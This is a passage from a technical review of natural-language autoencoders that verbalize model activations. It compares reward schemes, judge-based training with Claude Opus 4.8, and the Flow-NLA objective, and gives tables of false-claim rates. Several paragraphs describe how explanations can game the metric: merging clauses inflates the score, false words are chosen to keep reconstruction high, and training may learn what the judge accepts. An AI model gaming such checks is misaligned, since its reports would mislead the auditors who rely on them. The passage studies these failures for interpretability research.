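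Merging clauses alone can raise such a score. Suppose an explanation has one grounded clause and three ungrounded ones, for a score of 25 percent. If the verbalizer writes all four as one long clause, flipping that clause changes the reconstruction and the score becomes 100 percent, although the claims are the same. A reward for claims therefore needs a splitter that the verbalizer can't influence so easily, and someone should repeat the audit with a different splitter.

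Selecting text for a high reconstruction score is also risky. On Pythia-160M, Dingeto replaced true words in explanations with false ones. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but a false word chosen to keep the score high lowered it by only 0.022. When the target model had been trained with RECAP to keep such words readable, a probe ranked the true words above these chosen false words 95 percent of the time. With an ordinary target model, the probe did so 51 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

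Choosing explanations for truth is safer but helps little. As an earlier section reported, having a judge pick the best of five explanations lowered the false-claim rate by only about six points. Dingeto matched the explanations on specificity, so the judge couldn't lower the rate by picking the vaguest one, and used a different judge to measure the result. An auditor would have to generate five explanations instead of one and would still find that two claims in three were false.

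Training on truth changes the explanations more, and the timing matters. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each explanation's accuracy from 1 to 9, and added a term to the reconstruction reward:

added reward = β(s − 5) / 4

Here *s* is the judge's score, and β was 0.0213, so the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward.

Penalizing false claims throughout training made the NLA's explanations vague. Applying this penalty only in 50 extra steps at the end made claims substantially more accurate with little added vagueness. The NLA became less likely to mention a concept that researchers had injected into the activation, but its results on the other evaluations did not decline meaningfully.

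This is the most promising of the judge-based results, but Claude Opus 4.8 both supplied the reward and measured the improvement in accuracy, so the NLA may partly have learned what that judge accepts. Using a judge from another model family and testing against close matches would show how much of the gain is real. Dingeto found that a direct reward for truth did not raise the share of true claims on Pythia-160M, although that work used a different method and a much smaller target model.

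The reconstruction score is also a training target, and optimizing it for longer can make explanations worse in other ways. In Bazzani and Mossing's runs, explanations got better during the first 100 steps at revealing how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written, but later got worse at both even as reconstruction kept improving. Training probably replaced details that help an auditor but contribute little to the vector with details that contribute more.

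### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction reward itself, without using a judge, so that it also credits information that leaves the best single guess unchanged. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and trains it to remove the noise:

x = a·h + b·ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here *h* is the activation, rescaled coordinate by coordinate, ε is random noise, and *a* and *b* set how much of each the copy contains. An explanation earns a higher reward if it makes the noise easier to identify:

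R(h, z) = −½ ∫ E‖ε − ε̂(x, λ, z)‖² dλ

ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and λ = log(a²/b²) measures how clean the copy is. The integral runs from λ = −8, where the copy is almost pure noise, to λ = 8, where it is almost pure activation.

In the earlier example with two-number activations, explanation A fitted only (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but a standard NLA couldn't reward it for that. When Flow-NLA is given a noisy copy that lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), explanation A improves the estimate by ruling out (0, 1). If all four activations are equally likely, Flow-NLA's reward for A is higher than its reward for an uninformative explanation by about log 2, or one bit, which is the information gained by halving the options.

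Lek and colleagues trained both versions on three models. Usefulness in the table is the average of three scores, for identifying properties of the source text, picking the real continuation, and predicting the target model's type of response.

| Model and method | Usefulness | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of tokens in such claims | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
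| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 84.1 | 83.7% | 68.3% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 83.3 | 71.9% | 54.7% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 87.6 | 77.8% | 44.2% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 88.3 | 60.8% | 33.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 82.4 | 81.3% | 41.5% | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 81.1 | 72.8% | 38.9% | 0.75 |

With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported claims fell by 8.5 to 17 points, while average usefulness changed by less than 1.5 points. Some individual results changed more, such as a four-point drop in predicting Apertus's type of response. Still, late in training, Flow-NLA's explanations separated close matches nearly as well as the standard ones, so the method doesn't seem to have improved its support rate simply by making explanations vaguer.

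It is less clear why false claims became rarer. The theory explains how the new reward can credit information that the old one ignored, but the new reward is still computed without the source text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that training on it could also reinforce unsupported wording, and that differences in how they ran the models make it hard to attribute the whole improvement to the new objective. Even in the best case, three in five assessed claims lacked support, so explanations from Flow-NLA need the same claim-by-claim checks as any others.
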